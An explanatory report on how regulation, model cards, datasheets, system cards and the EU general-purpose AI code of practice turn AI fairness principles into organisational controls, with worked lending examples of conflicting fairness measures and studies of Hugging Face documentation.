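# How regulation, model documentation and impact assessments turn AI ethics principles into organisational controls

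## From ethics principles to checks inside an organisation

AI ethics principles are general statements, such as that artificial intelligence should treat people fairly, that people should be able to find out how it works, and that someone should answer for the harm it does. Companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of principles in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed them and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. In May 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that then had 36 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted its own set together with six other governments. Three days later the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a very similar set.

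The Australian government's voluntary principles are typical in their level of detail. The fairness principle is one sentence: AI systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not lead to unfair discrimination against individuals or groups. A bank employee who reads it does not learn whether to test the bank's lending model, on which groups, against what threshold, or whom to tell when the result is bad. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about these principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. Interviewees had been asked to pick the three or four principles most pertinent to their work, so the counts reflect what each interviewee thought relevant and do not prove that fairness was neglected.

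### The gap between principles and practice

The best-known argument that principles cannot guide conduct alone is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He observed that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have shaped what doctors do, and argued that the medical principles work because of the conditions in which doctors work. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas a company's developers work for an employer whose first duty is to shareholders. Medicine has a long record of professional norms, which the profession rewrote after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. It also has review boards and ethics committees that use principles to rule on individual cases. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, while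 most countries do not require software engineers to have a licence.

Vague wording makes matters worse. "Fair" has several defensible meanings that lead to different requirements, and often everyone can sign a statement only because it doesn't specify which meaning applies. Mittelstadt's most telling evidence is a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour outside AI, which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

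In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) argued that agreement was growing on the "what" of AI ethics, but that developers had little guidance on the "how". They reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found into a grid of five principles by seven stages of development, from business case to monitoring after launch. The tools clustered around explaining a model's outputs during testing. Few dealt with a system's effects in use, and most came with little help on how to apply them. Some could also be misused. Morley and colleagues imagine a lender that refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's gender, then gives the technically valid explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income were much higher. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) listed an overabundance of tools as one of five explanations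 for the gap between principles and practice, and proposed impact assessment as a way to close it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners. In the early studies, individuals tested for fairness on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe established procedures, and some practitioners now have documentation among their performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work lack the expertise for it, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies are based on interviews, so they are better evidence about routines than about whether products became fairer. There is very little evidence about the effect on products. *A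 Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools and found that most tested whether people could use a tool, not whether using it changed what they built.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) object to the idea that there is a gap between principles and practice. They argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users. Their case is software against human trafficking, a field full of people with strong ethical commitments. Choosing which features of an online advertisement count as signs of trafficking is more than a technical task, because some of those features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so the choice determines who comes under suspicion. This is a good objection, and it applies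 just as well to lending or hiring. Checks are still needed, but the record should include the choice of what to measure as well as the measurement.

### What makes something a control

A control is a step in an organisation's routine that can change or stop what the organisation does, and that leaves evidence that someone carried it out. For example, "We deal honestly with our suppliers" is a statement of values. A corresponding control is a check by a second employee, who compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note and signs it before the payment goes out. The clerk who entered the invoice cannot release the payment, and the company does not pay if the delivery note is missing. A year later, an auditor can check a sample of invoices for the signatures.

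The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets the federal government's standards for such routines. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, revised in 2025, distinguishes policies (statements of what management expects), procedures (the actions that carry policies out) and control activities (actions aimed at a specific risk). GAO's *Strengthening Accountability in the Federal Government* (2025) also uses the example of a payment, which has to arrive on time and reach the right recipient. GAO uses the word "controls" broadly, for policies and procedures together; it would call the second employee's signature a control activity. GAO acknowledges that even a well-designed system gives only reasonable assurance, because people make mistakes, employees collude and managers override the rules.

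Software teams use release gates, points in development that a model cannot pass without a test result or an approval. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning models in production, covers studies that build ethical requirements into gates, approval workflows and deployment controls.

### Instruments and roles

Documentation, assessments, audits and regulation can all supply such steps. Documentation describes a system in writing for people who did not build it. One form is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. In an assessment, normally done before a system is used, an organisation sets out whom the system may harm and what it will do about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a comparison of conduct with standards fixed in advance. *Closing the AI Accountability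 Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit a model internally against their own declared principles before launch. The vaguer those principles are, the less an auditor has to check the model against. Regulation can make any of these measures compulsory and set a penalty for non-compliance.

EU law assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The firm knows how it trained the model, while the chain knows who applied and who got the job. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes how a hiring system can discriminate even when each part looks compliant. For example, one component ignores protected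 traits, another ranks people to equalise selection rates, and the employer sets a cut-off that meets a legal rule of thumb. The employer is legally responsible but cannot inspect the vendor's approach to fairness.

### Fairness needs a measure, and measures conflict

An organisation has to decide what to count before it can check fairness. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay; in group B, 30 would. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors in either group, but it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

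By one common measure, demographic parity, this is unfair, because the share of approvals must be equal:

Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected that measure, partly because it rules out the perfect predictor. They proposed equal opportunity, which looks only at people who would repay:

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B).

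Here both sides equal 100%, so the predictor passes. A stricter version, equalised odds, adds the same condition for people who would default.

Equal approval rates lead to at least 30 lending errors, whatever the common rate. At 45%, the lender turns away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 15 in group B who will not. At 60%, it makes 30 bad loans in group B, and at 30% it refuses 30 good borrowers in group A. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender could meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

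Requiring equal approval rates still has some merit. Group B's lower repayment rate may itself result from low wages or earlier refusals of credit, and a lender that takes the rate as given passes that disadvantage on. Equal approval rates are also easier to check than equal opportunity. Anyone with the list of decisions can count approvals, but a lender cannot fully verify equal opportunity because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. That may be one reason why New York City's rules for hiring tools use an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates.

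Real predictors make errors, and this brings further fairness measures into conflict. Suppose the lender's model gives 80 people in group A and 40 in group B a 75% chance of repaying, and gives everyone else no chance. In group A 60 of the 80 repay, and in group B 30 of the 40, so the score means the same thing in both groups, which statisticians call calibration. If the lender approves everyone with the high score, everyone who would repay gets a loan in both groups. But so do half of those who would default in group A (20 of 40), compared with a seventh in group B (10 of 70).

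A better model would shrink this discrepancy, but only a perfect one could remove it without violating another fairness condition. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in both groups, the groups' repayers have equal average scores, and so do their defaulters. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or both groups repay at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for criminal defendants. Critics objected that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while defenders used a different measure and replied that it was calibrated.

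*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) treats the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates as a linear relation, which also appears in the loan example. If the lender approves a share t of repayers and a share f of defaulters in both groups, the groups' approval rates are 0.6t + 0.4f and 0.3t + 0.7f, which differ by 0.3(t − f). The approval rates are equal only when t equals f, meaning the model is no better than chance at telling repayers from defaulters.

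*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that after choosing a fairness measure, someone must still decide whether to compare groups by difference or by ratio. Approval rates of 60% and 30% differ by 30 percentage points, and rates of 6% and 3% differ by only three, but in both cases the lower rate is half the higher one. A limit on differences could allow the second pair when a limit on ratios would not.

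The people who choose fairness measures also disagree about which to use. In the credit scenario of *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders often preferred measures that look at individual circumstances, and only six applied one measure to every feature they had selected. AI experts, by contrast, often pick group measures such as demographic parity, which are easier to implement and familiar from legal settings. Deng and colleagues report cases in which practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding it, then defended the model with the ones they had picked. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, the EU AI Act requires bias detection but gives no guidance on which metric to use.

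### Five questions for every case

The answers to five questions determine whether a model card, an assessment or an audit works as a control. The table gives these answers for the invoice and for a hypothetical bank that takes its lending model seriously.

| Question | Paying an invoice | Launching a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The clerk and a second employee | A named owner of the model |
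| What must they record? | Order, delivery note, signature | The fairness measure, the reason for choosing it, results for each group |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The second employee, who can hold the payment | A credit committee that can refuse the launch |
| Who checks the record? | An auditor who samples invoices | An auditor with access to the bank's data |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | The money stays put, and the company corrects the fault | The bank withdraws the model and reviews the refusals |

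Deng and colleagues found studies in which nobody clearly owned the documentation, and others in which teams changed their models too fast to keep it up to date. Even a complete and accurate record can have no effect on a launch if no one with authority has to read it beforehand. This can lead to symbolic compliance, in which an organisation has the forms and offices a law calls for but does not make the change in conduct the law is meant to produce. External auditors do not make up for a missing decision-maker. GAO considers them outside an agency's internal control system, for which management remains responsible.

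Mittelstadt noted that the computing profession could impose few consequences by itself. Its two largest associations, the IEEE and the ACM, can expel a member who breaches their codes, but that person can still write software.

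## Model cards on Hugging Face

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a card with each model describing its intended uses, test results and limits. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models, later made the card the front page of each model it hosts. It supplies a template and encourages developers to use it, but it also publishes models without cards, and no law requires cards for most models. Because the cards are public, researchers can measure what developers report when cards are customary but optional.

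### The 2019 proposal

In 2018, released models usually came with little information about where they failed, so the people affected were often the first to find out. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card proposal, later tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. According to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), the programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women reached 33%.

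Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such gaps themselves and publish what they found. Their card takes one or two pages and has nine sections. "Model details" lists the model's maker, date, version and type, and an address for questions. "Intended use" covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, along with uses to avoid. "Factors" covers things that could change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting. The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the ones it tested, and explains any difference.

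"Metrics" lists the chosen performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the decision threshold, which is the score at which the model's answer switches from no to yes. Two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. If the training data is proprietary, the card should still give at least the distribution of groups in it. "Quantitative analyses" contains the test results. "Ethical considerations" covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them, and "caveats and recommendations" covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

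The card's fairness content is mostly in the quantitative analyses, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to disaggregate. A disaggregated evaluation reports test results separately for each group of people, and for combinations of groups, instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues show why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate checks by sex and race would have missed the problem.

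Developers who follow the proposal publish all the main error rates and explain which ones they prioritised, so they don't have to settle which definition of fairness is right. A reader who cares about equal opportunity can then check whether the groups have equal false negative rates (the share of true cases that the model misses). However, the proposal sets no standard that the results must meet, so a developer can report a large gap between groups, release the model anyway and still have followed the proposal.

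### A card for a smile detector

One of the paper's two example cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The authors tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The intended uses they listed were describing pictures to blind people and light-hearted applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs or picking out the happy ones. They ruled out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

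They then calculated four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. One of these, the false discovery rate, is the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, and it was much higher for older men than for any other group. An average would conceal this. In a hypothetical example, suppose the model labels 500 people as smiling, of whom 50 are older men. If it is wrong about 7 of the older men (14%) and 27 of the other 450 people (6%), the overall rate is 34 out of 500, or 6.8%.

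Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so an app that collects smiling photographs would miss a larger share of the men's. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be unsuitable for a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men could help. Disaggregated evaluation is meant to turn a general aim of fairness into specific measurements that help people decide when to restrict a model's use and how to improve it.

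The card also lists race and skin type among the factors likely to matter, but states that the model was not tested on them because no public set of smile photographs had those labels. Readers therefore know that the missing results do not mean that tests found no problem.

Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. They suggest that routine cards could help teams catch such faults earlier. This is plausible, but the example doesn't demonstrate it, because users had noticed the fault in the first version and the developers had already worked on it before anyone wrote the card.

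"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It says standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon, and recommends outside audits as well. A card is meant to accompany a model after a careful review has found that the model's benefits outweigh its risks. Someone could stop a release at that review, but the card's nine sections do not establish who carries it out.

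### Datasheets for datasets

A few months earlier, Gebru and colleagues had made a companion proposal that every dataset come with a datasheet. The idea came from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component has a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The proposed datasheet has questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. For example, the dataset's creators explain who paid for it, whether the people in it consented, which subpopulations it identifies, and which tasks nobody should use it for.

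The questions are meant for the data's creators as well as its users, and creators should read all of them before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. For this reason Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but teams tended to avoid answering it, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions to the relevant stages of the work. On a lawyer's advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The model card kept its separate ethics section, second from the end.

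The comparison with electronics slightly overstates the rigour of dataset documentation, because dataset creators had no standardised tests to report. A capacitor's datasheet relies on tests specified in international standards, which close to 20,000 experts help develop. Gebru and colleagues said that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains, always takes time to write, and may expose the organisation to legal risk.

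### What developers fill in

On Hugging Face, the card is a text file stored with the model's other files in its repository. In the largest early study of these cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected all 74,970 model repositories on the site on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them (43%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

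| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model. Far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed, even among the most popular models. Liang and colleagues detected performance results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, so the breakdown by group, the main idea of the 2019 proposal, was mostly missing.

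Limitations sections contained some useful warnings, for instance that a summarising model may ignore everything after the first 1,024 tokens (the word fragments such models process). Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections had a disclaimer, such as a note that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool.

The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the share with a limitations or evaluation section was falling. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may reflect newcomers more than changed habits among established developers. Environmental sections were also becoming more common, because model-building software that calculates the carbon emissions of training wrote about 85% of them automatically.

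### Do cards increase downloads?

Developers might take more trouble over cards if cards brought them users. The 90.5% figure can't settle this, because a well-staffed laboratory is likely to produce both a good model and a good card, and a model that is already popular gives its developer a reason to explain it. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card, using this equation:

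Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·P + β3·(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads relative to its earlier average. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for comparison models, and P is 1 after the cards were added and 0 before. Y changed by β2 for the comparison models and by β2 + β3 for the models with new cards, so β3 is the effect of the card after removing the general trend.

The cards went up in two batches. For the 26 models that received theirs in the week of 7 November 2022, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so β3 was about minus 0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. For the 16 models that received theirs a week later, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it is a poor explanation for the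 difference, although Liang and colleagues suggest it may have masked an effect in the first batch. An increase in the batch of 16 models and none in the batch of 26 is weak evidence that cards attract users.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied the question on a larger scale, though without an experiment. They compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models from February 2026 with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and contained more code examples and links. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, measured how much of the vocabulary of a draft documentation standard each card used. They found a weak rank correlation with downloads (about 0.3) in two small samples of ordinary models, and none among the most popular models.

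Even a solid correlation between cards and downloads would not show that cards do what Mitchell and colleagues designed them to do. Download counts include automated requests by software, and a longer card may attract people because of its sample code. More importantly, a good limitations section should sometimes discourage people from downloading a model. For example, a card has worked if a hospital reads that a model has never been tested on children and decides not to download it.

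### Newer counts

Cards have become more common. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025. About a third of them (753,881) had no card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). But only 183 had documentation containing any keyword related to harmful bias.

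A model card may contain little information, because some software creates cards automatically from the Hugging Face template, with "More Information Needed" where the content should go. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in nearly 1.6 million cards, leaving out common ones such as "the", and found that the two most frequent were "information" and "needed".

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (OSS means open-source software), removed such placeholders before counting. They examined 456,545 usable models from June 2024. About 15.9% had some documentation of an evaluation, and 2.2% had some documentation of risks or limitations. Roughly one in a thousand had both, along with a figure for carbon emissions.

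Other counts are higher. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports a machine-readable limitations field for 16.7% of some 97,900 models, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of 100 selected cards covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The percentages depend heavily on whether researchers include models without cards, how they choose the sample, and whether they count stock sentences. The 2.2% figure is the most informative for someone who picks a model at random and wants to know its risks, although Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge the quality of the text they found.

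In a sample of 7,092 models with open training data, those with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks, after adjustment for size, popularity and other features. Among 789 language models that had competed on a Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The size of this association is quite uncertain, because only about 69 of the 789 had any risk documentation and the statistical model included more than 20 variables. Its direction is still contrary to the hope that developers of technically stronger models will be more open about risks.

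*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), the best source on the content of individual cards, checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements for documentation, derived from 26 guidelines and several other sources. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five from models then trending on Hugging Face. Together, the praised cards touched on 13 of the requirements and the trending ones on 11. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation, but they contained almost nothing on fairness. Developers mentioned that the model might be biased without giving details of how they had looked for bias or reduced it.

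The sample of ten cards is small, and 43 requirements are a lot to meet. They include procedures for handling liability claims, which few hobbyists will have. The omission of fairness is harder to excuse, since the original template includes results by group.

### Why sections stay empty

The work required is part of the explanation. Individuals contributed 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and people in Hugging Face's own user research found the sections on limitations and risks among the hardest to write. The emissions section began to fill up once software did the work, which also suggests that effort matters. Writing a card took only 40 minutes in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) proposes having a language model do it. Testing the model is more demanding. To compare error rates by skin type, for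 example, a developer needs photographs labelled by skin type, which drafting text cannot replace.

In the larger of the two samples that Chakraborti and colleagues analysed, companies were not clearly more or less likely than other developers to document risks. Among the leaderboard models, they were less likely to do so. This suggests that cost alone does not explain why risks go undocumented, since companies should be better able to afford the work than amateurs.

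A more important reason for incomplete cards is that no reader can require developers to fill them in. Nobody reviews a card before publication, and a user who dislikes an empty section can only choose another model. If users had much leverage, the most popular models should have the fullest documentation, but Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in the documentation of their top 500 models. The developer mattered much more, apparently because developers write what their own internal rules require. Documentation for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain many safety-related keywords, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

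Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards as marketing, which fits both the leaderboard result and the cards' emphasis on capabilities. However, they inferred this from the cards and did not interview the people who wrote them. The many disclaimers suggest that developers also want to avoid blame. With a sentence such as "this model may produce biased output", developers protect themselves without telling users which groups the bias might affect.

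A partial model card can still be useful, because most users are not banks or hospitals. Someone who wants to summarise news articles needs to know which languages the model handles, how to run it and what the licence permits, and a card with only those facts is far better than a blank one. Developers can also describe some useful limits without testing the model on different groups. For example, a note that a model was trained mainly on biomedical text will stop some people from using it on contracts.

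This defence holds for low-stakes uses but fails when the model will help make decisions about people, because an empty section is ambiguous. The developer may have tested for bias and found none, found some and not disclosed it, or never tested. Mitchell and colleagues addressed this with a "factors" section, where the developer explains why it did not test something that probably matters. A short, honest explanation there is more useful than a page of general warnings. A complete card can also mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete reporting as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

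### The card as a control

| Question | Model card on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody. The site encourages the uploader, usually one person, to write a card. |
| What must they record? | Nothing. The template suggests test results and a section on bias, risks and limitations. |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | Each potential user, for their own use only. The developer has already released the model. |
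| Who checks the record? | Nobody as a rule. Hugging Face staff built a tool that detects whether sections are filled in, and researchers take occasional counts. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | Usually nothing. The page stays blank or incomplete and people can still download the model. |

The "intended use" section also does little to restrict how people use a model. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of their 500 models carried permissive open-source licences, which allow use for any purpose. Only 106 models had an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. Such a policy is hard to enforce unless it is part of the licence, and developers who have released a model's parameters can rarely see what people do with them.

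An organisation that downloads models can supply the missing parts itself. A bank could forbid its staff to use any model whose card lacks error rates for separate groups, name the person who decides on exceptions, and keep the card on file for its auditors. It would still have to test the model on its own applicants. Legislators can go further and require developers to produce the document, as the EU has done for high-risk systems in Annex IV of its AI Act. The largest AI companies have mostly switched to system cards, which are longer reports they write about their own products at release.

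## Documentation of frontier models under the EU's code of practice

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Most of these companies publish a system card or a long model card when they release one. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required them to document new models for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. A voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. Both the cards and the form cover fairness only briefly.

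### From model card to system card

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for models with a single task, such as detecting smiles. ChatGPT combines a language model with filters, hidden instructions and tools that OpenAI has added, and a fault in any of these can do harm. OpenAI therefore covered more than the model when it published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic later adopted the term "system card", while Google, Meta and xAI still call their documents model cards.

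*AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documentation for five frontier models of 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, covering biological risk, cyberattacks, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and attacks by outside testers. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own, and included an assessment of the model's welfare. Google and Meta covered energy and the environment, and xAI concentrated on which requests its model refuses. Fairness was not a main focus for any of the five.

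One reason is that the 2019 version of a fairness section is hard to write for a general-purpose model. A smile detector is right or wrong about a face, so its developer can count the errors for each group. A chatbot's developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants, and conversations aren't labelled with the user's race. Developers have tended to replace the table of error rates with a benchmark for stereotypes.

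OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) is about 60 pages long, but its section on fairness and bias is only a few sentences and a small table. The section reports one test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which has questions about age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, social class and sexual orientation. OpenAI gave each model's overall accuracy but did not break it down by category. Most of the rest of the card covers tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), deception and dangerous capabilities.

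BBQ questions come in two versions. For example, one version might describe a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old in a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't work the phone. The right answer is that there is no way to know. The other version adds a sentence making clear that it was the 25-year-old. A model that picks the older person in either version has probably relied on a stereotype. The test needs both versions because a model could get full marks on the ambiguous questions by always answering that there is no way to know.

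BBQ is a sensible test of what the model assumes about groups, but it does not measure how well the model works for them, so it is not a disaggregated evaluation in the sense of the 2019 proposal. An employer cannot tell from a good BBQ score whether the model would rank women's CVs below men's.

Developers can fairly say that they can't test every use of a model and that the employer has the applicants. The employer, or the firm that sells it the software, therefore has to do the testing, and it helps to know what the developer has already tried and found.

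### 947 names for a section

Comparing these documents is laborious because they have no common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documents for the five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face. Using fuzzy matching, which groups names with similar wording, it found 97 names for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence. The count somewhat exaggerates the disorder, because a human reader can guess that "Usage" and "How to use" mean the same thing. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for a regulator or customer who wants software to compare thousands of models.

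The researchers then built a scorecard worth 100 points, drawing on the documentation rules for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act and on an index from Stanford University. They weighted it towards safety:

| Part of the scorecard | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk (such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety) | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
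| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

Fairness and bias tests are one item within safety evaluation, worth 3 points out of 100, so a developer could omit them and still score 97. Jailbreak tests and a description of the model's architecture are worth 4 points each.

Software scored each item by searching the web for public documentation and having three language models independently label what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label became the item's score. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than three dollars.

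xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest losses were on deception (148 points), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth 4 points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it, and the losses amount to 74%, 62% and 58% of the maximum. Some of the 50 are vision models, though, and a section on deception may make little sense for a program that labels photographs.

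The ranking deserves caution for other reasons too. According to the paper, the scorecard has 23 items, but the published table lists 36. The paper doesn't give the number of points for an item that a document merely mentions, or explain what happens when the three language models choose three different labels. It reports no comparison with human graders, so readers can't tell how often the search missed a document. The scores also measure only completeness, so a developer that describes poor results in detail scores higher than one that briefly mentions good ones.

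The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the academic index on which the scorecard drew, is much less favourable. In its 2025 edition, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is due to new questions and newly included companies, so it is not a reliable measure of declining transparency. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14 each.

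xAI scores about 80% on one measure and 14% on the other. The index has many questions about where training data came from, how much computing power the developer used and what happens after release, which are the subjects companies are most secretive about. A transparency score depends mainly on which items are on the list. Fairness accounts for only 3 of the 100 points on the *Atlas* scorecard, so a company's score there is almost no evidence of how it handles bias.

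### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and to inform businesses that build on the models. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks these models pose. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help providers comply, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

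Signatories have to document every item listed in the *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use a different layout. For each item, the form has boxes for three possible recipients: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (firms that build the model into their own AI systems).

| Item | Authorities, on request | Downstream firms |
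|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | No |
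| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | Yes |

Downstream firms should receive the parts of the documentation form intended for them without having to ask. Authorities receive theirs only after a request from the AI Office, which must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Authorities that receive the information must protect trade secrets. The public has no right to any of the information in the form. Signatories publish contact details, and the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) only encourages them to consider publishing more. However, the Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training.

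Only one item in the form mentions bias. In a recommended 200 words, the provider describes any methods it used to address identifiable biases while collecting or processing the training data. The item includes the words "if any", so a provider that used no such methods can truthfully write "none". The form has no item for the results of bias tests, or any other tests, because the code covers evaluation in its safety chapter instead.

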